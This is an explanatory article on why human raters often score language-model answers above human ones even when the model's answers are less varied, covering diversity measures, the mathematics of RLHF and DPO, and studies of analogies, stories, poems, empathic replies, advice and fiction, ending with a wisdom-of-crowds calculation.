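# When Human Raters Prefer Model Answers That Are Less Diverse Than Human Answers

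## How ratings train a model, and how the variety of answers is measured

Developers use human judgements, among other things, to shape the text that a large language model produces. Raters either score a single answer to a question or choose the better of two. Developers use these ratings to compare finished models and to train new ones, so later models tend to produce the kinds of answers that raters favour.

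Researchers have asked models and people the same questions and then had raters judge the answers one at a time. The raters often score the model's answers higher, even when the model repeats the same few answers and people give many different ones. This can happen because variety is a property of the whole set of answers, which no rater sees. For example, a rater who reads "oak" in reply to "name a tree" cannot tell whether the next ninety-nine replies were also "oak".

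### Five answers to one question

Suppose 100 people answer a question and between them give five different answers, A to E. A model answers the same question 100 times and gives only A and B. Raters then score each answer from 1 to 7.

| Answer | Mean rating | People who gave it (of 100) | Model replies (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 40 | 85 |
| B | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| C | 4 | 15 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 10 | 0 |
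| E | 2 | 10 | 0 |

To compare the two sources, weight each rating by how often the source gave that answer. The people average 0.40 × 6 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.10 × 2 = 4.75. The model averages 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × 5 = 5.85. (Weighting of this kind is ordinary practice: Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, used it on word analogies, where the most frequent answers made up 64% of human output and 85% of model output.)

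The model's average is more than a point higher than the people's, even though A is the best and most frequent answer in both columns. The gap comes entirely from how often each source gives each answer, and most of it comes from C, D and E. If the people dropped those three and kept A and B in the proportion of 40 to 25, their average would rise to about 5.6.

The most frequent answer of a source is its modal answer, and the proportion of replies it takes up is the modal share: 40% for the people, 85% for the model. The rare answers at the other end form the tail. Modal share is easy to read but ignores everything below the top answer. Entropy takes in all the shares:

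$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$, and entropy is measured in bits. A source that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, and one with five equally common answers has an entropy of about 2.3. In the example, the entropy is about 2.1 bits for the people and 0.6 for the model. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy. This is 4.3 for the people and 1.5 for the model.

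Real differences can be as large as the one in the invented example. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models for one-word examples of everyday categories and compared them with the first examples that people had listed in an older psychological survey. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. For trees, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's. For fruit, "orange" was the first answer for 14% of people but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. These figures pool many models, so they reflect both how much each model repeats itself and how much the models agree with each other. The models left out answers that people gave and added few new ones, since 92% of the models' answers matched one that some person had given.

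### From base model to assistant

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a question $x$, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Each time the question is asked, the software draws an answer from this distribution, so the answers can differ. The 85 and 15 in the example are estimates of two of the probabilities in this distribution.

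Training begins with a base model, which learns only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how such a model behaves. The base version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, was given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a list of dated news items and a note on the calendar. Tülu 3, a model of the same size that had been trained further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

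That further training is called post-training. It usually starts with imitation, in which the model trains on example answers until it reliably replies to questions instead of continuing them. Preference training follows, and recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for early assistants, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 example answers, then human comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

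Preference data can be scores for single answers or choices between answers, and developers mostly train on choices. In Anthropic's early work, raters marked on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer, but the developers used only which answer the rater preferred. Lambert points out that this answer need not be correct, since the rater only has to prefer it to the alternative.

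### Turning choices into a score

To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, here called its reward, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer $i$ to answer $j$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

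If two answers have equal rewards, raters are equally likely to choose either one. If we treat the ratings in the example as rewards, raters would choose A over B 73% of the time (a difference of 1) and A over E 98% of the time (a difference of 4). Adding the same amount to every reward does not change these probabilities.

A reward model is a language model that developers have altered so that it outputs one number for a question and an answer. They train it on many recorded choices, each with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, by minimising the average of

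$$-\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$$

which is small when the chosen answer has the clearly higher reward and large when the order is wrong. The number that comes out is the same for every rater. If 73 raters in 100 prefer A to B, the fitted difference is 1, and it is 1 whether 73 people always prefer A and 27 always prefer B, or all 100 waver and pick A about three times in four.

### Optimising the score

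Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, adjusts the model so that its answers earn high rewards. Left unchecked, this would push the model toward whatever the reward model happens to score highest, including text on which the reward model is simply wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model as it stood after imitation training. The quantity they maximise is

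$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the model gives. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

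The distance is zero when the two are identical. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the distance is penalized. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is meant to keep the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety by preventing mode collapse, the concentration of output on a few high-reward answers.

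This maximisation has an exact solution, and a few steps lead to it. Put both terms under one average, so that the aim is to maximise the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into minimising the average of $\log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$, which is the same as

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The lower part of the fraction is nearly a probability distribution. It only fails to add up to 1, and dividing by its sum over all answers, $Z(x)$, repairs that. The average is then a KL divergence between the model and the repaired distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which training cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions match. So the best possible model is

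$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: take the starting distribution, multiply each answer's probability by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, and rescale.

If the starting model gives the five answers in the same shares as the people did (40, 25, 15, 10 and 10%) and the rewards are the mean ratings, the solution with $\beta = 1$ gives A 77%, B 18%, C 4%, and D and E about 1% combined. Entropy falls from 2.1 bits to 1.0, and the average rating rises to 5.7. A's share is 92% if $\beta$ is halved and 62% if it is doubled. If all five answers had the same reward, the exponential factors would cancel and the starting shares would not change, whatever the value of $\beta$. The ideal solution therefore narrows the output only to the extent that rewards differ, and small differences have a large effect when $\beta$ is small.

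The penalty is also asymmetric. It grows large when the model gives an answer that the starting model almost never gave, because the ratio inside the logarithm becomes huge. Dropping an answer adds much less. If the model stopped giving C, D and E, which made up 35% of the original distribution, and kept A and B in proportion, the KL divergence would be only 0.43. The divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting distribution to the trained one, would be infinite. The penalty is supposed to protect variety, but it does rather little to prevent the loss of less common answers.

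Two common variants keep the same basic structure. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, developers rearrange the solution above to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. They then train the model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. In the other variant, a language model replaces the human rater as an AI judge. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI judgement less than a cent, and describes human data as noisy but with little bias, and AI data as biased but with little noise.

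### Measuring spread when no two answers are alike

Modal share and entropy work for one-word replies. But two stories or two pieces of advice are almost never identical, so counting exact matches would make every source look as varied as possible. For these longer texts, researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

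The usual measure of variety is mean pairwise similarity, the average similarity between the embeddings of every pair of answers in a set. A high value means the answers vary little. In the five-answer example, if identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different ones 0, the mean is about 0.27 for the people and 0.75 for the model.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, object that this average loses sensitivity as a set grows more varied. Take sets of equally common, wholly different answers. With two, the average dissimilarity (1 minus the similarity) is 0.5, with four it is 0.75, with eight 0.875, so each doubling of the real variety moves the number less. Their alternative starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between all $n$ answers. They divide it by $n$, compute its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ (numbers that sum up the structure of the table, and which here add up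 to 1), and take the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The result can be interpreted as the effective number of distinct answers. It equals 1 when all the answers are the same and $n$ when no two have anything in common. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 count as about 1.75 answers, and two with a similarity of 0.9 count as about 1.2. In the example, the result is 4.3 for the people and 1.5 for the model, the same as the figures obtained from the entropy.

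*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, late 2026) compared 21 measures and showed more clearly how much the choice of measure matters. It split diversity into variety (how many kinds of item there are), balance (how evenly the items fall among the kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are from one another). For each component, it built series of five 10,000-item datasets in which only that component changed, then checked whether each measure ranked the five correctly. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, rises as mean pairwise similarity falls. It did well on artificial data, but on sentences from Wikipedia its rank correlation with the true order fell to roughly half. The Vendi score reached 0.77 there, averaged over the three components, and graph entropy, a less common measure, reached 0.88, but no measure responded to one component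 alone.

The results also depend on the embedding. When Su and colleagues used one that captures writing style, the measures could not detect differences in meaning. Mean pairwise distance did noticeably better or worse depending on which of three meaning-based embeddings they used. Their test used large collections of sentences, and the measures may behave differently on a few dozen answers to one prompt. Still, a claim of narrowing is weaker when it rests only on mean pairwise similarity than when several measures support it.

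### What a single answer can stand for

Measures of spread describe how varied a source's answers are, but they don't determine which answer a model should give when it gives only one. Suppose 100 residents are asked how many days a week their town should close its main street to cars. Forty-five want all seven, 35 want none, and 20 want weekends only.

The mode, or most frequent answer, is seven days. The mean is 3.55 days, which nobody proposed. The consensus could be weekends only, if both larger camps prefer it to the other camp's plan. Suppose raters from this town compare the three answers in pairs, and the 20 who want weekends split evenly between the other two. The weekend answer beats seven days by 55 to 45 and beats none by 65 to 35. If developers fit a reward model to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the weekend answer gets the highest score, although only a fifth of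 the residents proposed it. Training on preferences can therefore move a model away from the most common human answer as well as toward it. In the five-answer example, the best-rated answer was also the most common one, but the method does not guarantee this.

A model need not settle on one answer. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how AI systems might serve people with different values, defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic, and the street question fits each of them.

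Under Overton pluralism, the model sets out every reasonable answer in its response. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political views the public considers acceptable.) Asked about the street, the model would give the case for closing it all week, for closing it at weekends and for leaving it open. This suits requests for advice. But someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice makes fringe views look as reasonable as the others.

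Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully adopts a perspective on request. It would argue for keeping the street open to cars if asked to answer as a shopkeeper who depends on passing drivers, and might argue for closing it if asked to answer as a parent on the school run. It is hard to decide which perspectives to allow and to avoid caricature, since shopkeepers, for example, disagree with each other.

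Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a particular population would. Over 100 separate requests, it would answer "seven" about 45 times, "none" about 35 times and "weekends" about 20 times. A researcher who wants to try out a survey on simulated respondents needs a model that does this. But the approach requires a named population, which a general-purpose assistant lacks, and it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are in that population.

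These aims affect the measures of spread differently. A model that gave the same three-sided overview of the street question every time would fully meet the Overton definition but have an entropy of zero. A rater could see all of that model's variety in one response, whereas distributional variety appears only across several replies. A rater who thinks weekends are the best answer will also mark down most of the replies that a distributionally faithful model has to give. Sorensen and colleagues argue that RLHF assumes models should fit an average human preference, and so treats differences between people as noise.

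Researchers offer three explanations for why raters often favour the less varied source. The common answers may simply be better, as in the five-answer example, where the rarest answers were the weakest. Raters may prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers, a tendency called typicality bias. Or answers may become less varied when developers combine many people's judgements into one score and optimise a model against it. None of these explanations establishes how much of people's disagreement a model should preserve.

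## Studies in which raters preferred the less varied source

An experiment can show that raters prefer the less varied source only if it measures both the ratings and the variety of each source's answers. Many experiments measure only the ratings. Measuring both is easiest when the answers are one word long.

### Word analogies

A word analogy problem gives three words and asks for a fourth, as in "king is to queen as man is to what?" Liu and colleagues took 846 of these problems from an experiment published in 2020, in which people gave 26,265 answers. They gave the same problems to six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model received every problem 40 times, in four different wordings. The models gave 203,040 answers, nearly eight times as many as the people, but only 5,943 of them were distinct, compared with 9,136 of the people's.

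The researchers then recruited 390 American adults to judge 4,048 completed analogies built from the largest of the three problem collections. A rater might see "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to shock" and rate how similar the two relationships were from 1 to 7. Eight to ten people rated each analogy, and the researchers excluded the 13% of raters who failed most of the attention checks.

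Five of the six models scored higher than people. GPT-5-mini had the largest lead, at 0.18 points, followed by o4-mini (0.17), Qwen3-235B (0.15), DeepSeek-V3.1 (0.13) and Gemma-3-27B (0.08). Qwen3-32B was level with people. The five differences are reliable but small on a seven-point scale.

When the researchers compared only the modal answers, no model kept a significant lead, and two scored below people (Qwen3-32B by 0.10 points and Gemma-3-27B by 0.08). So the models' advantage came mostly from the non-modal human answers. Non-modal answers made up 36% of what people said and 15% of what the models said. The average lead across the six models was about 0.12 points, and the models' modal share was 21 percentage points higher. If the modal answers were equally good in both sources and the non-modal answers equally weak, the non-modal answers would need to be only about 0.6 points worse than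 the modal ones (0.12 divided by 0.21) to account for the whole lead.

Although the models' answers were less varied than people's overall, they included good answers that nobody in the human sample gave. Raters scored 1,869 answers that only models had given, and 217 of these (about 12%) scored higher than the best human answer to the same problem. For example, "shock" averaged 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", averaged 5.62.

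The models' lead was larger on problems where their answers were rarer words than the people's, so the raters weren't simply rewarding common words. The lead was also larger where the models' answers better preserved the relationship between the first two words, which the researchers measured with embeddings. For example, subtracting the embedding of "king" from that of "queen" and adding the result to that of "man" should give a point near "woman". Answers closer to the predicted point tended to do better. Both patterns held when the comparison included only modal answers.

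However, raters did favour the obvious reading of an ambiguous relationship. A diary is both written by a person and about a person, so "diary is to person as biography is to" can be completed in two ways. People tended to answer "author" and models "subject". Both answers are legitimate, but raters preferred "author". They also preferred "meal" to "feast" as the counterpart of "dirge", although a feast is a particular kind of meal just as a dirge is a particular kind of song. Liu and colleagues therefore think their ratings understate how often the models were right. The study gives mixed evidence on whether raters reward familiarity, since they liked unfamiliar words but familiar interpretations.

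Human and model answers sometimes differed but received similar ratings. For "infancy is to cradle as childhood is to", people named beds and models named playgrounds and swings, and raters scored the two about equally. But for "novice is to inexperience as child is to", raters scored the models' "immaturity" 0.35 points higher than the most common human answer, "youth".

A few features of the design affect the size of these gaps. For the four open models, the researchers set top-p sampling to 0.9, which limits each step to the most probable tokens that together account for 90% of the probability. This cuts off part of the models' tail, so some of the difference in modal share comes from the setting rather than the models. The setting has little effect on the comparison of modal answers. The researchers also left out answers that only one participant or one model had given, which removes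 the rarest human answers. If those answers were weak, the true rating gap is larger than reported. Finally, the human answers were several years old, so people had completed "Everest is to mountain as Charles is to" with "prince".

### Stories, poems and scientific prose

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, measured how raters scored short stories and how varied the stories were, although people rather than a model wrote them. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

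Stories from the group with up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories from people working alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable a story seemed. With one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%. Doshi and Hauser measured spread by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and by 0.72 with up to five. The scores of the unaided stories covered a range of 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range.

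The stories became more alike, but raters found them more novel. No rater saw a whole group of stories. However, access to five ideas raised ratings more than access to one, but raised similarity slightly less. The evidence that the stories became more alike also relies on one embedding and one kind of similarity measure, and such measures performed unevenly in the tests by Su and colleagues.

The benefit went mainly to weaker writers. Before starting, each person took a quick creativity test that asked them to list ten words as different as possible. Among people with low scores, access to five AI ideas raised ratings of how well written their stories were by up to 26.6%. People with high scores gained almost nothing. AI help improved the weaker stories, much as the models in the analogy study gave fewer weak answers than people did.

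A later experiment, *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, found that each story combined more genres as the AI did more of the creative work, from an average of 3.45 without AI to 4.07 when AI did the most. (GPT-4o assigned the genres.) The stories also drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy, crime and science fiction. Each story looked more varied on its own, so a reader of only one would miss that writers were moving toward the same few genres.

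The rating gap was much larger for poems. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, chose five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and added the first five poems that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in each poet's style. In the rating experiment, 696 people judged poems from a set of ten, half of them by AI, on 14 qualities. The AI poems scored 1.05 points higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale, and every AI poem outscored every human one. The gap was largest for rhythm, at 1.17 points, and was not significant for originality.

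The raters seldom read poetry. In a companion experiment with 1,634 people, 90% said they read poetry a few times a year at most, and participants identified a poem's source correctly only 46.6% of the time. Porter and Machery suggest that such readers like the AI poems because they are simpler, and that they mistake the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence from a machine. The preference also depends on not knowing the source. Telling people that a poem was written by AI rather than a human poet lowered its quality score by 0.81 points.

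Porter and Machery did not measure how varied the poems were. The AI poems may have been more uniform, since 89% of them rhymed on every line, compared with 40% of the human poems. The rating experiment used only ten poems, so the size of the gap in ratings may also depend heavily on which poems the researchers happened to draw. Davis (2024) gave the opposite verdict on the poems in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, and newer experiments on literary writing, discussed below, have used stronger models and trained readers.

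Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, had GPT-3.5 revise paragraphs from 3,000 computational linguistics papers, using typical requests such as "Please polish the following text". Twenty researchers in the field then compared a total of 200 pairs of originals and revisions. They tended to find the revisions clearer (d = 0.38) and more exciting (d = 0.26). Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium. The preference was weaker for authenticity, and for trustworthiness it was too small to be statistically clear. The result for clarity is unsurprising, since many of the requests asked for clarity in some form.

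The vocabulary within each revised paragraph was less varied, though not on every measure. Miletić and Falk did not test whether the revised paragraphs resembled one another more than the originals did, so their study shows a preference for polished text but not whether polishing makes texts more alike. *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?* also leaves that question open. Its 21 raters preferred the AI title to the human one in 61.8% of 1,049 comparisons.

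### Empathy, argument and advice

AI replies to people in distress are a clearer case of high ratings combined with low variety. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, collected replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Freelancers with a background in psychology wrote some of the replies, and GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 generated the others. Raters gave the human replies an average of 3.71 for empathy and the three models' replies 4.18, 4.14 and 4.20. The models' advantage on this task is well established, and one review that the researchers cite found that AI did better in all 19 comparisons it covered.

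To measure how varied the replies were, the researchers defined ten tactics, such as validating someone's feelings, giving advice or sharing a similar experience. They labeled the phrases in each reply with a letter for the tactic used, then searched the resulting sequences for common patterns. One short pattern alternates between restating the person's situation and validating their feelings, then moves on to advice and information, and may include sympathy or encouragement along the way. It appeared in 88 to 92% of the models' replies and 61% of the people's. A longer version matched 83 to 90% of the models' replies and covered most of the text in the replies it matched.

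A single reply from a model was about as varied as one from a person, with both using just over five different tactics on average. The models were less varied only across many replies, where they kept using the same tactics in the same order. They never shared a personal experience, which 17% of the human replies did, and they rarely asked questions.

The figures probably overstate the contrast somewhat. The researchers developed the template on the same replies they measured, and in a second sample it matched 60 to 83% of model replies. They also limited the models to 150 words but gave the people no length target, which may have made the models' replies more uniform. Still, *HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional support conversations, found a similar pattern across 15 support strategies. Models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while people used a more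 balanced range, yet raters sometimes found the models more empathic.

*Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025) compared human and model replies to harmful comments. The model replies were less diverse, yet 77.4% of evaluators said that if they had written the comment, a model's reply would convince them more easily than a human's. The model replies were friendlier and more patient. They were also more than twice as long, so the preference could partly reflect the extra room for argument.

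Less varied output can also be better by measures that don't depend on taste. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compared model output with human book reviews and human solutions to programming problems. The models' solutions used a narrower range of algorithms but were more often correct and efficient, which researchers can check by running the code. The models' book reviews were less varied because they were overwhelmingly positive, even for books that had divided human readers, so they left out opinions that readers might want to know about.

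The evidence on everyday advice is mostly about ratings rather than variety. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to 50 posts on a Reddit self-discipline forum with two highly rated human comments on each post. The raters were people who give advice at work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors. Without knowing which replies came from AI, they ranked both models above even the most upvoted human comments, and GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on most qualities. The researchers did not compare how varied the human and AI replies were.

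Other comparisons of advice have gone against AI. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten qualities (d = 0.27 for overall quality). Advice in the style of an online community did not beat AI on overall quality, and people thought its source was less knowledgeable. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, people judged messages for a weight-loss programme. The AI messages improved considerably between two phases of the study, but people still rated the human ones slightly more helpful (d = 0.15). The results clearly depend on who supplies the human text, as AI does well against forum comments but less well against experts.

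### Readers who preferred human writing

Raters disagree most sharply about fiction. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) reanalysed five collections of stories with ratings from 101 readers. Business students preferred AI film synopses to human ones 57.6% of the time. Literature students preferred AI stories 23% of the time, and two panels of critics and other literary professionals preferred them 13% and 2% of the time.

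The raters' expertise may not explain this difference, because the studies also used different human writers. The business students compared a small language model's writing with that of ordinary people. One panel of critics compared GPT-4's writing with that of the novelist Patricio Pron, and the other compared several models' stories with stories from *The New Yorker*. A model might beat an average amateur and lose to a professional, whoever is judging.

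Marco and colleagues also mapped the texts by 17 measurable features, including sentence length, range of topics and changes in emotion. In the business students' collection, the readers' favourites clustered in one region of the map. By eye, about 50 of the 61 AI synopses and about 39 of the 61 human ones fell in that region. This resembles the analogy study, in which people also produced more answers that raters liked less.

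In the literature students' collection, by contrast, the five human stories were close together, while the 60 AI stories, written by 12 models, were widely scattered. The students still mostly preferred the human stories. The *New Yorker* stories were also close together. So readers who prefer human writing are not necessarily choosing the more varied source, although there are too few human stories here to show much about how varied human fiction is.

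*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) had expert and general readers judge the same texts, which makes it possible to test whether expertise itself matters. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged unlabelled pairs of human and AI passages, and the writers never judged their own.

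The trained writers preferred the human passages for quality by nearly eight to one (odds ratio 0.13), while the general readers leaned toward AI (odds ratio 1.82). The trained writers also agreed with one another far more, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. Since both groups saw the same kinds of passages, the difference in preference must come from the readers. It may reflect a taste shaped by one kind of literary training as much as a finer sense of quality, because the trained writers came from the same programmes as the people who wrote the human passages.

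*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the reasons readers gave for their preferences. Lay readers praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences. The trained writers talked about the narrator's voice and specific images, and marked passages down for platitudes and for explaining too much. The number of writers, the task and the agreement figures all match the earlier paper, so the two are best treated as one experiment and not as independent confirmation.

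The trained writers seem to have disliked the models' default style rather than machine writing as such. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of a single author, the trained writers also came to prefer the AI passages, with an odds ratio of 1.87, and the general readers' odds ratio rose to 5.42. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers had penalised passages that detection software recognised as AI, partly because those passages contained more clichés. After fine-tuning, that penalty largely disappeared. The default style is presumably rather uniform, since software can recognise it in 97% of passages, but the researchers did not measure how varied the passages were.

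However, expertise alone does not make raters prefer human text. The computational linguists preferred the revised paragraphs, and the experienced advice-givers preferred GPT-4o to Reddit. These raters knew the subject or the situation, but they were mostly judging whether a text was clear and helpful. The literary readers were judging voice and originality of expression, and they were comparing the AI text with work by writers trained in both.

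How much raters read from one source may also matter. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), raters found that the quality of model replies fell as a conversation went on, while the quality of human replies held steady. Perhaps people notice repetition once they have read enough of it, but a model can also lose track of a long conversation, and the ratings do not separate these explanations.

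The table lists the main comparisons. A dash means that the researchers did not compare the spread of the two sources.

| Task | Raters | Rating gap | Gap in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word analogies | 390 US adults | Models up to 0.18 points higher (scale 1–7) | Modal share 85% for models, 64% for people |
| Stories with up to five AI ideas | 600 adults | Novelty 8.1% and usefulness 9.0% higher with AI | Similarity 0.72 points higher with AI (scale 0–100) |
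| Empathic replies | Independent raters | Models 4.14–4.20, people 3.71 | Short template fits 88–92% of model replies, 61% of human ones |
| Replies to harmful comments | Human evaluators | 77.4% more easily convinced by the model | Models less diverse |
| Film synopses | 68 business students | AI preferred 57.6% of the time | About 50 of 61 AI texts in the favoured region, 39 of 61 human |
| Revised scientific prose | 20 researchers | Revisions clearer, d = 0.38 | – (less varied vocabulary within paragraphs) |
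| Poems | 696 adults | AI 1.05 points higher (scale 1–7) | – |
| Self-discipline advice | Experienced advice-givers | Models ranked higher | – |
| Literary passages | 516 general readers | AI favoured, odds ratio 1.82 | – |
| Literary passages | 28 trained writers | Human writing favoured, odds ratio 0.13 | – |

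## The view that typical answers are rated higher because they are better

The simplest explanation for these results is that typical answers are better. There are usually more ways to get an answer wrong than right, so people who know the answer tend to agree, while people who don't tend to give different answers. Rare answers should therefore be wrong more often than common ones, and a source that stops giving them deserves a higher rating. In the analogy experiment, for instance, Liu and colleagues traced the models' lead to the long tail of weak answers that people gave.

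### One user, one answer

Most people who ask a model a question read only one reply, and a good reply is more useful to them than a random draw from what the population would say. In the five-answer example, a model that matched the proportions of people's answers would give D or E, which raters scored 3 and 2, to one user in five. A model that always gave A would give every user an answer that raters scored 6.

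The argument is even stronger for questions of fact. Suppose 60% of people know how to treat a burn and the other 40% hold various beliefs that would make it worse. A model that gave answers in the same proportions would give bad advice to 40% of the users who asked, while a model that always gave the most common answer would advise all of them correctly.

The argument is weaker when users want different things, because the answer with the best average rating may not suit all of them. It is also weaker when one user wants a list of ideas. Finally, the argument is only about how good a reply is for each user separately. If many people bring their replies to the same decision, the decision may be poor even though each reply was good.

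### The weight of an ox

A central answer can also be more accurate than most individual answers when hardly anyone knows the truth. The best-known example comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess how much an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards bearing their guesses, threw out 13 that were defective or illegible, and analysed the other 787. Some entrants were butchers and farmers, and others probably relied on whatever information they had come across.

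*Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) reports that the median guess of an ox's weight was 1,207 lb, 0.8% above the actual weight of 1,198 lb. Individual guesses varied much more, with half between 1,162 and 1,236 lb and about a tenth below 1,074 or above 1,293 lb. Galton chose the median because a majority of the entrants would have rejected any other figure as too high or too low.

Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets and found small copying errors. The corrected median guess was 1,208 lb, and the ox weighed 1,197 lb. The mean guess was also 1,197 lb, to the nearest pound. Only one entrant guessed the correct weight, so the mean was more accurate than the other 786 guesses.

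A model that always answered "1,197 lb", the average of the entrants' guesses, would deserve a higher rating than the entrants, despite having no variety. But nobody could have found that average without their varied guesses, some too high and some too low.

### How individual errors cancel

A short piece of algebra shows how much the average owes to the spread. Call the true value $t$, the guesses $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and their mean $\bar{x}$. Each person's error is the distance from the guess to the mean plus the distance from the mean to the truth:

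$$x_i - t = (x_i - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x} - t)$$

Square both sides and average over all the people:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 + (\bar{x} - t)^2 + 2(\bar{x} - t)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})$$

The last term is zero, because distances above the mean and distances below it always cancel. Moving the first term on the right to the other side gives

$$(\bar{x} - t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

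The squared error of the crowd's mean equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their guesses. Since variance is never negative, by this measure the mean is always at least as accurate as the average individual. For the ox, the standard deviation was 61.9 lb, so the variance was about 3,830. The mean's error was zero, so the average squared individual error was also about 3,830.

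Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 140. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600. Three copies of a model all guess 120.

| Source | Guesses | Average squared individual error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 80, 110, 140 | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| Three copies of a model | 120, 120, 120 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

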